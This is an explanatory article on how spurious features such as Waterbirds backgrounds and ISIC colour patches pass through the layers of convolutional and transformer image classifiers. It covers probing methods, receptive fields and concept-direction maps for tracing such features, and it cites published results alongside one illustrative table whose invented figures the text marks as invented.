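# How a spurious visual feature passes through the layers of an image classifier, and where it is lost

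## What does it mean to trace a spurious feature through a vision model?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each label in a fixed set. Training adjusts the network until its scores agree with the labels on a large collection of examples. The network can therefore learn to use any feature that predicts the label, including a spurious one, which only tends to appear alongside what the label describes. For example, a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds may rely partly on the water in the background. Tracing a spurious feature means following it from the pixels through the network's layers to the scores, to find which layers it is present in, where it is lost, and whether it changes the classifier's answer.

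A *spurious feature* is a visible property that correlates with the label in the training data but does not make the label true. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not in the test data. A *core feature*, such as the shape of a bird's bill, still predicts the label when the spurious feature no longer does. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.

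A spurious feature is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut only if the model relies on it. Some papers use the two terms interchangeably, but a network can train on a perfect spurious correlation without relying on it. Murali and colleagues showed this by training a ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network) to sort stacks of two small pictures into two classes. The lower picture, a coat or a dress, carried the core feature. The upper picture was spurious but matched the label perfectly throughout training. When the upper picture was a handwritten digit, blanking it out at test time reduced accuracy to 50.8%, which is chance level. When it was a photograph of an airplane or a car, accuracy stayed at about 99%. The correlation was perfect in both cases, but digits are easier for this network to sort than clothes, while airplanes and cars are harder.

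An earlier workshop version of that work, *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, states as a general rule that shortcuts are only those spurious features that are easier than the core features. This looks right as a tendency but a bit too simple as a definition, as one of the group's own results shows. The easiest cue tested was a white patch, 5 by 5 pixels, in a corner of the upper picture. With the upper picture blanked out, accuracy averaged 69% over four runs, with a spread of 20 points, so in at least one run the network had learned a good deal of the core feature anyway. Ease also depends on the architecture. Suppose every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. A network that is sensitive to location can solve the task using the patch alone, but the patch is useless to a network that ignores the location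 of what it detects.

Finding out whether a particular model has a shortcut therefore requires testing that model. One way is to add or remove the spurious feature in an image, keep everything else fixed, and record the change in the prediction. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) instead train two copies of a network, one on data with the correlation and one on data without it, and count how many more errors the first copy makes on clean test images.

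### Waterbirds and ISIC

Waterbirds is one of two datasets that recur throughout this literature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The label and background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

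In the other dataset, the spurious feature arose by accident. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains a public archive of skin-lesion photographs, which models are usually trained to classify as benign or malignant. Many of the benign photographs also show a bright elliptical patch beside the lesion. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) identifies the patches as colour calibration charts, and *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) attributes them to a study of moles in children. In the training split used in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), 5,526 of 11,840 benign images (47%) contain a patch, and none of the 1,571 malignant images does. Every image with a patch in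 this split is therefore benign, whereas the absence of a patch only lowers the share of benign images from 88% to 80%. In Waterbirds, either type of background is informative about the class.

A model can rely on either cue and still have high average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, on Waterbirds in the usual way and got 97.3% average accuracy on test images. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst, was 60.0%. The average stays high because they weight each group by its share of the training data, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of it. If the model gets 40% of that group wrong, the average drops by about half a percentage point. The problem doesn't show up in training accuracy either, since the network fitted the training images of every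 group perfectly.

Le and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on both datasets, using test sets in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label as it did in training. Their results include ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which is the other main type of image classifier.

| Model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ISIC, average | ISIC, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
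| ResNet-50 | 88% | 63% | 83% | 22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87% | 65% | 83% | 16% |

Their averages count every test image equally, so the 88% here and the 97.3% above measure different quantities. The ISIC archive has no malignant lesions with patches, so Le and colleagues had to make that group by inserting patches into malignant images. Malignant lesions are hard for these networks to classify even without patches. Le and colleagues' ResNet-18 recognised 57% of malignant images without a patch and 37% with one, so the patch accounts for roughly 20 points. The 47-point gap between the 84% average and 37% also reflects the difficulty of the class.

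Waterbirds allows a cleaner comparison, because Le and colleagues could put the same test birds on both backgrounds and vary the correlation in training. When each class was split evenly between backgrounds, ResNet-18 recognised 84% of waterbirds on land and 83% on water. At the original 95 to 5 split, it recognised 46% on land and 91% on water. When every training bird appeared on its matching background, the figures were 22% and 94%. The network's reliance on background was therefore a matter of degree, and even in the last case it classified some birds on mismatched backgrounds correctly.

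For ISIC, the most direct evidence of reliance comes from Nauta and colleagues, who used VGG16, an older convolutional network. When they pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, the share that the classifier flagged as malignant fell from 0.886 to 0.191. The shortcut explains only part of this fall, because pasting in patches also lowered the share for a classifier retrained on images with the patches digitally painted out, from 0.839 to 0.512. Painting skin over the same spots did not produce comparable drops, which rules out covering part of the image as the explanation. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the retrained classifier reacts to the patch as something unfamiliar. The learned correlation therefore probably accounts for about 37 percentage points, the difference between the two falls, rather than the full 70.

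Average performance did not reveal this either. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) trained VGG16 on ISIC once with the patch images and once without them. Both versions reached an AUC of 0.93 on the full test set (AUC is the chance that a random malignant image gets a higher malignancy score than a random benign one).

### One image through two architectures

Tracing a feature through a model requires knowing what it passes through. Our example is a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph of a lesion, with a coloured square of 32 by 32 pixels pasted onto it. The square covers about 2% of the image. Real ISIC patches are elliptical and vary in size, but using a square lets us count exactly.

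A convolutional network turns the photograph into a *feature map*, a grid of positions with a vector of channel values at each one. Every layer computes the vector at a position from a small neighbourhood of positions in the layer below, using the same weights everywhere on the grid. ResNet-50 arranges its layers in blocks, and each block adds its result to its input. Deeper in the network, the grid gets coarser and the vectors get longer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) examines a ResNet-50 in which the grid goes from 28 by 28 with 512 channels to 14 by 14 with 1,024, and ends at 7 by 7 with 2,048.

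*Global average pooling* then replaces each channel's 49 values with their mean. A layer table in *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that reuses the network, lists the input to this step as 7 by 7 by 2,048 and the output as 1 by 1 by 2,048. The output vector is the *embedding*, the only input to the classification layer. In the last step, the *readout*, that layer computes the score of class c as w<sub>c</sub> · e + b<sub>c</sub>, where e is the embedding, w<sub>c</sub> is a learned vector of weights and b<sub>c</sub> is a learned constant.

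Since 224 divided by 7 is 32, each of the 49 cells in the final grid corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the image. If the coloured square lines up with the grid, it fills one cell's block; otherwise, it overlaps up to four blocks. Cells farther away can also respond to the square, because many layers of overlapping neighbourhoods lie between the pixels and the final grid.

The vision transformer starts from the same pixels and never coarsens the grid. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) divides an image of height H and width W into HW/P² patches of P by P pixels. In ViT-B/16, P is 16, so this photograph becomes 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values. A linear map turns them into a vector of length 768, called a token, and the model adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the image. The model also prepends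 one extra token, the *CLS token*, which starts as the same learned vector for every image.

Twelve layers then update all 197 tokens. Each layer has two steps:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

Here z is the set of tokens entering the layer, z″ is the set leaving it, and LN is a normalisation that rescales each token's vector. In the attention step, each token receives a weighted sum of vectors computed from all the tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens' contents. Twelve *attention heads* do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP, a small two-layer network, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the classification layer receives only the CLS token, normalised once more.

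Attention is therefore the only route by which the coloured square can reach the scores. The square fills 4 of the 196 patch tokens when it is aligned with the grid, and touches up to nine when it is not. Four in 196 is 1 in 49, the same proportion as before, but ResNet-50 gives each final position the same fixed weight in the embedding, while the transformer's weight on the square's four tokens can differ between images, layers and heads. Information that is still only in a patch token after the final attention step cannot reach the scores.

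Unlike the square, the Waterbirds background surrounds the bird and fills a large part of the image. It is therefore present at many positions in either model, and averaging over positions is much less likely to remove it.

### Three ways to lose a feature

Suppose someone pastes the square onto the photograph and the class scores don't change. The square has been lost somewhere, but you can't tell where from the scores alone, and "lost" could mean different things, all of which depend on what you can predict from the activations. A feature is *decodable* at a layer if a stated kind of probe, such as a linear classifier trained on that layer's frozen activations, predicts the feature on images it wasn't trained on.

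- *Erased*: the feature is not decodable at any position of the layer. Perhaps no channel responds to it any longer.
- *Diluted*: the feature is decodable at some positions but not in the embedding. In ResNet-50 this is what happens if one cell's response disappears among the other 48 when the network averages them. The transformer analogue is a square that stays legible in its four patch tokens and never gets into the CLS token, although "diluted" is then a slightly loose word, since the cause may be that attention never fetched it.
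- *Unread*: the feature is decodable in the embedding but has no effect on the class scores.

A spurious feature can be present in the embedding and still go unread by the final layer. Suppose the square shifts the embedding by a vector δ. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, and the square changes that difference by (w<sub>benign</sub> − w<sub>malignant</sub>) · δ. If δ is perpendicular to the difference of the weight vectors, the prediction does not change, however large δ is. A two-class readout is sensitive to only one direction in the embedding. In ResNet-50, that leaves 2,047 perpendicular directions in which a feature can be perfectly decodable without affecting the decision. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks retain spurious features in their representations after learning the core feature sufficiently well, most noticeably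 when the spurious feature is the simpler one. Retention does not prove that a feature goes unread, but it makes that a realistic possibility.

A feature can count as erased by the definition above and still affect the prediction. For example, a channel in a middle layer might become more active for anything suggesting a benign lesion, whether a smooth outline or a coloured patch. Later layers might keep this channel but drop whatever distinguished the patch from the outline. A probe for the patch would then do poorly on ordinary images, so the patch would count as erased, or nearly so, even though its contribution to "benign" remained and could still decide the prediction. Failing to find a feature in the late layers therefore doesn't show that the model isn't using it as a shortcut. Testing that requires changing the feature and checking whether the output changes.

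### Why information can only fall while decodability can rise

There is a general limit on what later layers can contain. Let S be the presence or absence of the square, X the image, and H<sub>k</sub> the complete activations at layer k, including whatever a skip connection carries past it. Each layer computes its activations from those below and from nothing else, so the variables form a chain: S → X → H<sub>1</sub> → H<sub>2</sub>, and so on. For any such chain a theorem called the *data-processing inequality* guarantees that

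I(S; H<sub>k+1</sub>) ≤ I(S; H<sub>k</sub>)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. Whether the square is present is at most one bit. Once the full set of activations at some layer has lost part of that bit, no later layer can get it back.

Yet Alain and Bengio, who make this argument, also found that deeper layers of ResNet-50 predict the label better. They trained linear probes for the 1,000 ImageNet categories at successive depths, and the error fell from 0.99 at the pixels to 0.31 at the last block. Some of this improvement may come from the longer vectors. To keep the probes manageable they averaged each channel over the grid, so the probe at the pixels had three numbers to work with and the last one had 2,048. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks with 1,024 channels, where the length of the vector stays the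 same. (The averaging also means that probes of this kind cannot separate an erased feature from a diluted one.)

The two facts are compatible because mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. Murali and colleagues point out that a lossless encryption of an image has exactly as much mutual information with the label as the image itself. A layer can also discard information and still make the rest easier to use. For example, let a and b be the brightness of the left and right halves of a patch, each either −1 or +1, and suppose the property of interest is whether the halves differ. No straight line in the (a, b) plane separates the "same" cases from the "different" ones. Now let a layer output |a − b|, which two rectified units can compute together. The output is 0 when the halves match and 2 when they differ, so a linear probe can now separate the cases perfectly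 with a threshold, even though the layer has reduced two bits to one.

If a linear probe fails to detect the square at layer 5 but detects it at layer 9, the information was already present at layer 5 in a form that the probe could not use. Whether a feature counts as "erased" therefore always depends on the kind of probe. Measuring mutual information would avoid this dependence, but it is intractable to compute for activations with this many dimensions.

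The inequality also applies only to complete layers. A single position can gain information, because it draws on other positions in the layer below. In ResNet-50, a cell next to the coloured square can start to register the square as each convolution widens the region the cell depends on. The CLS token is the extreme case, because it enters the first layer identical for every image and so contains no information about the photograph. *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers* (2021) describes how it then accumulates information about the other tokens through self-attention. All its information about the square comes this way, and at any layer it can contain no more than all the tokens together contained one layer earlier.

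## How can one tell at which layers the feature is still present?

The basic method is to run images with and without the feature through the frozen network, record the activations, and train a simple classifier at each layer to tell the two kinds of image apart. If the classifier can do this on new images, the feature is decodable at that layer. Most of the effort goes into making sure that the classifier could not have used anything except the feature to separate the images.

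### Making the images

*Paired images* are two images that are identical except that one contains the spurious feature. One can make a pair for the coloured square by pasting the square onto a copy of a lesion photograph that has no patch. Pasting also covers some skin and leaves sharp edges, so a probe might learn to detect any pasted square, whatever its colour. Pasting a skin-coloured square in the same place on the other image prevents this, because the two images then differ only in the colour of the square.

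Removing a feature is harder than inserting one, because something has to fill the gap. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, discard image pairs in which the removal failed, changed much of the rest of the image or left obvious editing artefacts. For Waterbirds, they keep the bird fixed and change only the background, using the dataset's own compositing procedure, so there is no gap to fill. They also keep only pairs in which removing the feature lowers the predicted class's score by a minimum amount. This filter suits their study of how long a feature's influence lasts, but a test of presence should omit it, because it discards images in which the feature is present but has little or no effect on that score.

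The feature must also be independent of the true class. In the Waterbirds training set, a probe that detects only the type of bird can still predict the background with 95% accuracy. On images where each type of bird appears equally often over land and water, the same probe gets 50%. An inserted feature is easy to balance by pasting the square onto the same share of benign and malignant images. Tsoy and Konstantinov did something similar with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. For their clean training data, they blended a random handwritten digit into the corner of every picture, so that the digit did not predict the class.

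With ready-made images, the alternative is to drop images until the groups are the same size. Uselis and Oh (2025) did this with held-out Waterbirds images in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (OOD stands for "out of distribution"). This can discard most of the data. In the split that *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses, the validation set has 1,199 images but the smallest group has 13, so balancing the four groups would leave 52. That is far too few to train a probe with 2,048 weights, so compositing new pairs is the better option.

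Both images of a pair should go into the same set when you divide the images into training and test sets for the probe. Otherwise, a probe for the class might classify a test photograph correctly only because the other image of the pair was in the training set.

The next step is to check that the feature survives preprocessing. A common procedure resizes the image until its shorter side has 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224 by 224. On a square image, this removes 16 pixels from every side. A 32-pixel square in the corner of the resized image keeps only a 16 by 16 piece, a quarter of its area, and a 10-pixel watermark in the corner disappears entirely. Wider photographs lose more. A 1,024 by 768 photograph shrinks to 341 by 256 pixels, and the crop then removes about 58 pixels each from the left and right. The resizing also shrinks a 32-pixel square in the original photograph to about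 11 pixels. It is best to inspect the array that enters the network, because later tests cannot distinguish a square removed by the crop from one erased by the network.

### Recording the activations and training the probes

The natural place to record activations is the output of each block, after the block has added its result to its input. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks and ViT-B/16 has 12 layers. Recording inside a block can mislead, because a feature that is missing there may still be carried by the skip connection.

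The pairs allow a quick check before any training, which is to subtract the activations for the image without the square from those for the image with it. In the first layers, the difference should be large where the square is and zero far away from it. If it is zero everywhere, the square never reached the network. But a nonzero difference doesn't mean the feature is decodable, because the square might change the activations differently in every photograph, so that no single rule detects it.

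A linear probe is a rule of this kind. For layer k it computes

p = σ(w<sub>k</sub> · h<sub>k</sub> + b<sub>k</sub>), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−t</sup>)

where h<sub>k</sub> is a vector of activations from that layer and p is the estimated probability that the square is present. Training chooses the weights w<sub>k</sub> and the constant b<sub>k</sub> to minimise

−(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> [s<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub> + (1 − s<sub>i</sub>) log(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)] + λ‖w<sub>k</sub>‖²

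over n training images, where s<sub>i</sub> is 1 if image i contains the square and 0 if it doesn't. The last term penalises large weights, and a separate set of validation images determines how heavy the penalty λ should be. The network itself stays frozen throughout.

For comparison, a second probe of the same form predicts the true class label instead of s<sub>i</sub>. Both probes' accuracies on the test images are plotted against depth. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on each if the classes are balanced. If both curves collapse at the same layer, the most likely explanation is a recording error or a layer that is hard to read in general. If only the curve for the square falls, the loss is specific to the square.

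Uselis and Oh's results show how much depends on the images used to train a probe. They trained linear probes for the type of bird on a frozen ResNet-50 that had been through ordinary Waterbirds training, counting eight layers before the classification layer. At the eighth layer, probes trained on balanced images reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.9%, and probes trained on the original correlated images reached 79.4%. The activations came from the same network both times. One layer earlier the figures were 94.0% and 86.7%. The class is therefore about equally decodable at both layers when the training images are balanced, and correlated images do more damage at the last one. Uselis and Oh suspect that the last layer's features are too specialised to the training data. (The balanced figures are slightly flattering, because they come from settings chosen on the test set.)

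### One position or the pooled vector?

The vector h<sub>k</sub> can contain the activations at a single position or their average over all positions. The average is convenient because it is small. After ResNet-50's first group of blocks, it has only 256 numbers, while the full feature map has 56 × 56 × 256 = 802,816. But if a probe on the average fails, the feature may have been either erased or diluted by the averaging, so one also needs a probe on the activations at the square's position.

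If the 32-pixel square lines up with the grid, it covers 64 cells of the 56 by 56 map, 16 cells at 28 by 28, four at 14 by 14 and one at 7 by 7. The single-position probe gets the vector from one of these cells, and from the same cell in the image without the square. The known location of the square should determine which cell is used, because someone who tries all 49 cells of the last map and reports the best accuracy will usually find one that looks good by luck.

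The following accuracies are invented, but they show how the curves can separate.

| Feature map | Square, from its own cell | Square, from the pooled vector | Class, from the pooled vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 by 56 | 98% | 91% | 58% |
| 28 by 28 | 98% | 84% | 63% |
| 14 by 14 | 96% | 67% | 74% |
| 7 by 7 | 93% | 56% | 83% |

The first column shows that the square is still easy to detect at the last feature map, in the cell it occupies. Pooling then dilutes it, so the pooled probes alone would wrongly suggest that the network gradually erases it. If the first column had also fallen to about 50%, the square would count as erased, at least for linear probes at that cell. If the pooled column had stayed above 90%, the square would have reached the embedding, but this would not show whether the classifier uses it.

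The numbers in the last row follow from a simple case. Suppose one channel responds to the square, and the square raises its value in the covered cell by three standard deviations. If the values are normally distributed, the best threshold classifies 93% of images correctly. The average over 49 cells rises by only 3/49, or about 0.06 standard deviations. If that average already varies between images by 0.2 in the same units, the best threshold on it classifies only 56% correctly. A real probe can do better by combining channels, but 56% would be weak evidence on a small test set. With 400 images, a probe with chance-level accuracy will score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time.

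In a vision transformer, the single-position probe reads a patch token. If the classification layer receives the CLS token, the patch token should be compared with the CLS token rather than with an average of the patch tokens.

### What the first probing studies found

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used linear probes to test which features a network represents when more than one predicts the label. Each image contained one object, in one of ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, at a random position and angle. They trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on seven classes, and then trained probes for shape, colour and texture on the upper layers.

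In one experiment, shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly. Colour was nearly perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet, and shape much less so. At two of the three layers probed, shape was even less decodable than in a network with random weights, so training had suppressed it. When shape and texture were the two predictive features, shape was more decodable than texture. The order was the same in ResNet-50. Before training, colour is also the most decodable of the three and texture the least, which suggests that training favours features that are already easy to decode.

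Hermann and Lampinen also varied how closely a second feature matched the one that defined the label. The second feature was generally no more decodable than in the untrained network until the match reached 90%, when it became slightly more decodable. Most spurious features are also imperfect predictors, so a correlation in the data need not strengthen them in the upper layers. However, the target feature was perfectly reliable in these experiments. When the core feature is hard to learn, as with malignant lesions, strengthening an imperfect feature would improve the network's predictions more.

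The study is less informative about where features disappear. In AlexNet, features irrelevant to the label became less decodable as they passed from the last convolutional layer through the two fully connected layers. But the same decline occurred in untrained networks, and Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed those two layers to 29 units each for this dataset. At least some of the loss may therefore be due to the narrow layers rather than to training.

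In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) examined every stage of ResNet-50, counting the initial convolution as stage 1 and the four groups of blocks as stages 2 to 5. They redrew photographs of single objects in five different textures each, which gave them pairs of images with the same shape (one photograph in two textures) and pairs with the same texture (two photographs in one texture). A channel whose values are strongly correlated across same-shape pairs presumably represents shape, and likewise for texture. From these correlations they estimated the share of each stage's channels that represents each property. They also trained a single convolutional layer on each frozen stage to mark the object's pixels, and another to predict each pixel's class. Each prediction uses a three-by-three neighbourhood of positions, and the score is the overlap between the predicted and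 true regions divided by the total area they cover.

| Stage | Shape share | Texture share | Object outline | Class of each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 70.6 | 50.9 |

ImageNet classifiers often rely on texture where people would go by shape, and texture's share is still twice that of shape at the last stage. Training on images with randomised textures changes the shares almost only at the end of the network. In stage 5, the shape share rises to 26.2% and the texture share falls to 23.3%, while the first three stages barely differ from those of the ordinary network.

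The shape and texture shares are relative scores that add up to 100% together with a remainder, so a growing shape share can reflect a loss of texture. In *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023), the two shares traded off almost one for one across a large pool of models, with a correlation of −0.91. The last two columns of the table don't have this problem. The outline is about as readable at stage 4 as at stage 5, while the score for each pixel's class improves by 17 points, so a feature's presence and its connection to a class can appear at different depths. Combining stages 2 to 5 raised the outline score to 77.3, so the earlier stages contain some readable shape information that the last stage alone lacks.

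Recent layer-by-layer studies have mostly measured quantities related to the presence of a spurious feature, such as how well the class can be decoded or how much each layer adds to the error rate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about the feature itself. It groups images by maps of the activations that contributed to their predictions. When the spurious feature was background brightness, the maps from layer 6 separated bright from dark images into two clusters more clearly than those from layer 12, the penultimate layer. For three other datasets, including face photographs and tissue slides, the penultimate layer usually worked best, and finding the right layer took considerable trial and error. These maps combine the feature's presence with its influence on the output, so they can't replace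 probes, but the results are a good reason to examine every block, not only the last.

### Where probes mislead

A powerful probe can learn the task itself. A large network trained on first-layer activations could learn to find the square much as it would from pixels, so its success would be little evidence of how the layer represents the square. Linear probes can also mislead, because they can overfit. In 2,048 dimensions, a linear rule can separate 2,049 points in general position in any way, so with 2,000 training images it can fit random labels perfectly. Only accuracy on new images counts as evidence, and it is better to have many more training images than dimensions.

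*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about how strong a probe should be. Some prefer the weakest probe, so that its success is due to the layer, and others prefer the strongest, because a weak probe underestimates what the layer contains. Spiridonov and colleagues use a series of probes. In nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, they took the vector that a convolution outputs at one position and tried to reconstruct the small patch of activations that the convolution had read. They started with a linear decoder and then added hidden layers 1, 4 and 16 times as wide as that vector. They also trained decoders on shuffled targets to measure how much a decoder can fit when the targets are unrelated to its inputs.

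At layers that compress their input, wider decoders kept recovering more, so Spiridonov and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds. Whether a trained layer did better or worse than a random one depended less on the decoder, with the linear and widest decoders giving the same result in 18 of 20 cases. For the coloured square, the equivalent would be to follow the linear probe with a probe that has one small hidden layer, then one with a larger hidden layer, and to run each probe on shuffled labels too. If accuracy on new images is clearly above 50% after shuffling, something is leaking from the training set to the test set.

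Reconstruction scores cannot replace probing for the square directly. They measure the share of variance that the decoder recovers, and a small feature adds so little variance that it could vanish with little effect on the score. Each score also covers only a single convolution, so it leaves out whatever passes along a skip connection.

Many features can be decoded even from an untrained network, so a probe's score needs to be compared with its score on an untrained copy of the same architecture. Hermann and Lampinen showed an untrained AlexNet large letters made up of small copies of another letter. Linear probes on its last convolutional layer identified both letters with more than 60% accuracy, when guessing would give 4.3%. Islam and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks by decoding object outlines from the last stage of ResNet-50. With a one-layer read-out, the trained network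 scored 70.6 and the untrained one 48.0, which was higher than the trained network's score at stage 1. A three-layer read-out raised the scores to 79.8 and 58.0, so the scores depended heavily on the read-out, but the gap stayed at about 22 points.

The trained network's accuracy is enough to show whether the square is present at a layer, even if random weights would also have let the square through. The untrained baseline is needed for any claim about the effect of training. An accuracy of 90% means that training strengthened the feature if the untrained copy gives 70%, but suppressed it if the untrained copy gives 98%.

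Layers also differ in dimension, so a curve may rise only because the vectors in later layers have more entries. To control for this, one can limit the comparison to blocks with the same number of channels, or project every layer onto the same number of random directions before probing. Keeping the directions along which activations vary most is riskier, since a small square may barely change the activations along them. The penalty λ needs tuning separately for each layer, because a value that suits 256 channels may be wrong for 2,048. Uselis and Oh repeated their analysis with a control for dimension, and again with nonlinear probes, and reached similar conclusions both times.

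When a linear probe fails, one can next try a small nonlinear probe, single positions instead of the average, and more training images. If all of these fail too, the evidence that the feature is gone is much stronger. Hermann and Lampinen found a similar case in an experiment without images. Their inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string carried an easy feature that a linear rule can extract, and the other half carried a harder one that requires a nonlinear rule. When the network relied on the easy feature, linear probes on its last hidden layer could not reliably recover the hard one, and nonlinear probes did little better.

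The same experiment shows why a successful probe doesn't prove that the classifier uses the feature. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy feature matched the label. Even when it matched only half the time, which is no better than chance and so no help in classification, it could still be decoded from the last hidden layer with fairly high accuracy. Tsoy and Konstantinov similarly criticize both early studies for examining representations without connecting them to errors on test images. Only intervening on the feature or the activations can show whether the classifier uses what a probe has found.

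## How can the feature be followed from place to place and from layer to layer?

A successful probe shows that the coloured square can be decoded from a layer's activations, but not which positions contain that information or which later activations depend on it. To find out, researchers compare maps of activations with the feature's known location, pass a score backwards through the network to see what contributed to it, or split each layer's activations into many simple features and measure which earlier features affect which later ones. With any of these methods, they have to account for the fact that a position in a deep layer no longer corresponds to a single region of the image.

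### How a local feature spreads

A position's *receptive field* is the part of the image that can affect it. In a convolutional network, a filter k positions wide adds (k − 1) × j pixels to the width of this field, where j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer below. ResNet-50 has one filter of width 3 in each block, so the first blocks add 8 pixels each and the last ones add 64 each. The table applies this rule to the 32-pixel square, for the common version of ResNet-50 in which filters of width 3 also increase the spacing between positions.

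| Feature map | Cells the square covers | Width of receptive field | Cells the square can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 by 56 | 64 | 35 pixels | about 270 of 3,136 |
| 28 by 28 | 16 | 91 pixels | about 230 of 784 |
| 14 by 14 | 4 | 267 pixels | all 196, if the square is near the centre |
| 7 by 7 | 1 | 427 pixels | all 49 |

In the last map, a cell's receptive field is almost twice as wide as the image. But Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) note in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* that the actual influence is concentrated in a much smaller, roughly Gaussian region called the *effective* receptive field. You still can't tell from this region which pixels produced a given activation in a given image.

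Kim and colleagues calculate this for convolutional networks one layer at a time. The vector v at a position is a sum of contributions from positions in the layer below, and the share of a contribution u is

μ = (u · v) / ‖v‖²

For example, if v = (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) from one position and (0, 4) from another, the shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. The pixel map for v is then 0.36 times the first position's pixel map plus 0.64 times the second's. Repeating this layer by layer from the pixels upwards gives every cell its own map. If a cell over plain skin has 30% of its map inside the coloured square, the square has spread to that cell.

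In a vision transformer, attention connects all the tokens, so the theoretical receptive field is already the whole image in the first layer. Each patch token keeps some of its own content but picks up content from elsewhere, so in a late layer a token over plain skin may carry information about the square. The token's place in the grid shows where the network stores the information, which may differ from where the information came from.

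In both architectures, subtracting the activations of paired images shows how far the square's effects have spread, but not what the changed activations encode. Activations at a position may change because they represent the square or because the square has altered how they respond to the lesion.

### Comparing an activation map with a mask

The simplest way to locate a feature is to look at where a channel is active. But one channel may respond to several unrelated things, and one feature may involve many channels. Researchers therefore often use a *concept direction*, a vector w with one weight per channel, which they can fit in the same way as a linear probe. The comparison has four steps:

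1. Mark the pixels that belong to the feature. For a pasted square, the mask is known exactly.
2. Compute w · h<sub>p</sub> at every position p, where h<sub>p</sub> is the vector of activations there. This gives a map of how strongly each position matches the direction.
3. Bring the map and the mask to the same resolution, and apply a threshold to the map. The threshold should come from other images.
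4. Divide the area that the map and mask share by the total area they cover. This is the *intersection over union* (IoU), which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

The IoU falls when the feature spreads beyond the square. At 14 by 14, the square covers four cells. If the map marks those four and five of their neighbours, the IoU is 4/9, or 0.44. At 7 by 7, the square covers one cell, and a map that marks it and its eight neighbours scores 1/9, or 0.11, even though it is centred on the right place. A falling IoU can mean that the feature has spread or that the grid has become too coarse, while the feature remains easy to decode. The location of the square should also vary between the images used to fit the direction. A transformer's tokens encode their positions, so if the square is always in the bottom left corner, the direction may mark that corner instead of the square.

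The score rises with depth for objects. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, fitted directions for more than 50 objects in seven networks, including VGG16 and ViT-B/16. When they fitted one direction to all the training images of an object, the average IoU was 0.23 in early layers, 0.38 in middle layers and 0.45 in late layers. When they fitted a direction to each image separately and averaged the directions, it was 0.27, 0.40 and 0.48. The results varied widely between objects and models, with standard deviations around 0.25.

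Schwalbe and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether these directions also encode background. They pasted the same objects onto different scenes and compared the IoU on each type of scene with the IoU on arbitrary scenes. In late layers, the IoU for a boat was 21% higher on open land and 38% lower in front of machinery. Machinery lowered the IoU for nearly every object, perhaps because of its rich texture, so that drop alone is weak evidence of a bias. The differences between objects are stronger evidence. Forest raised the IoU for a ladybird by 18% and lowered it for a potted plant by 6.5%. A direction meant to represent an object can therefore also use the surroundings as evidence.

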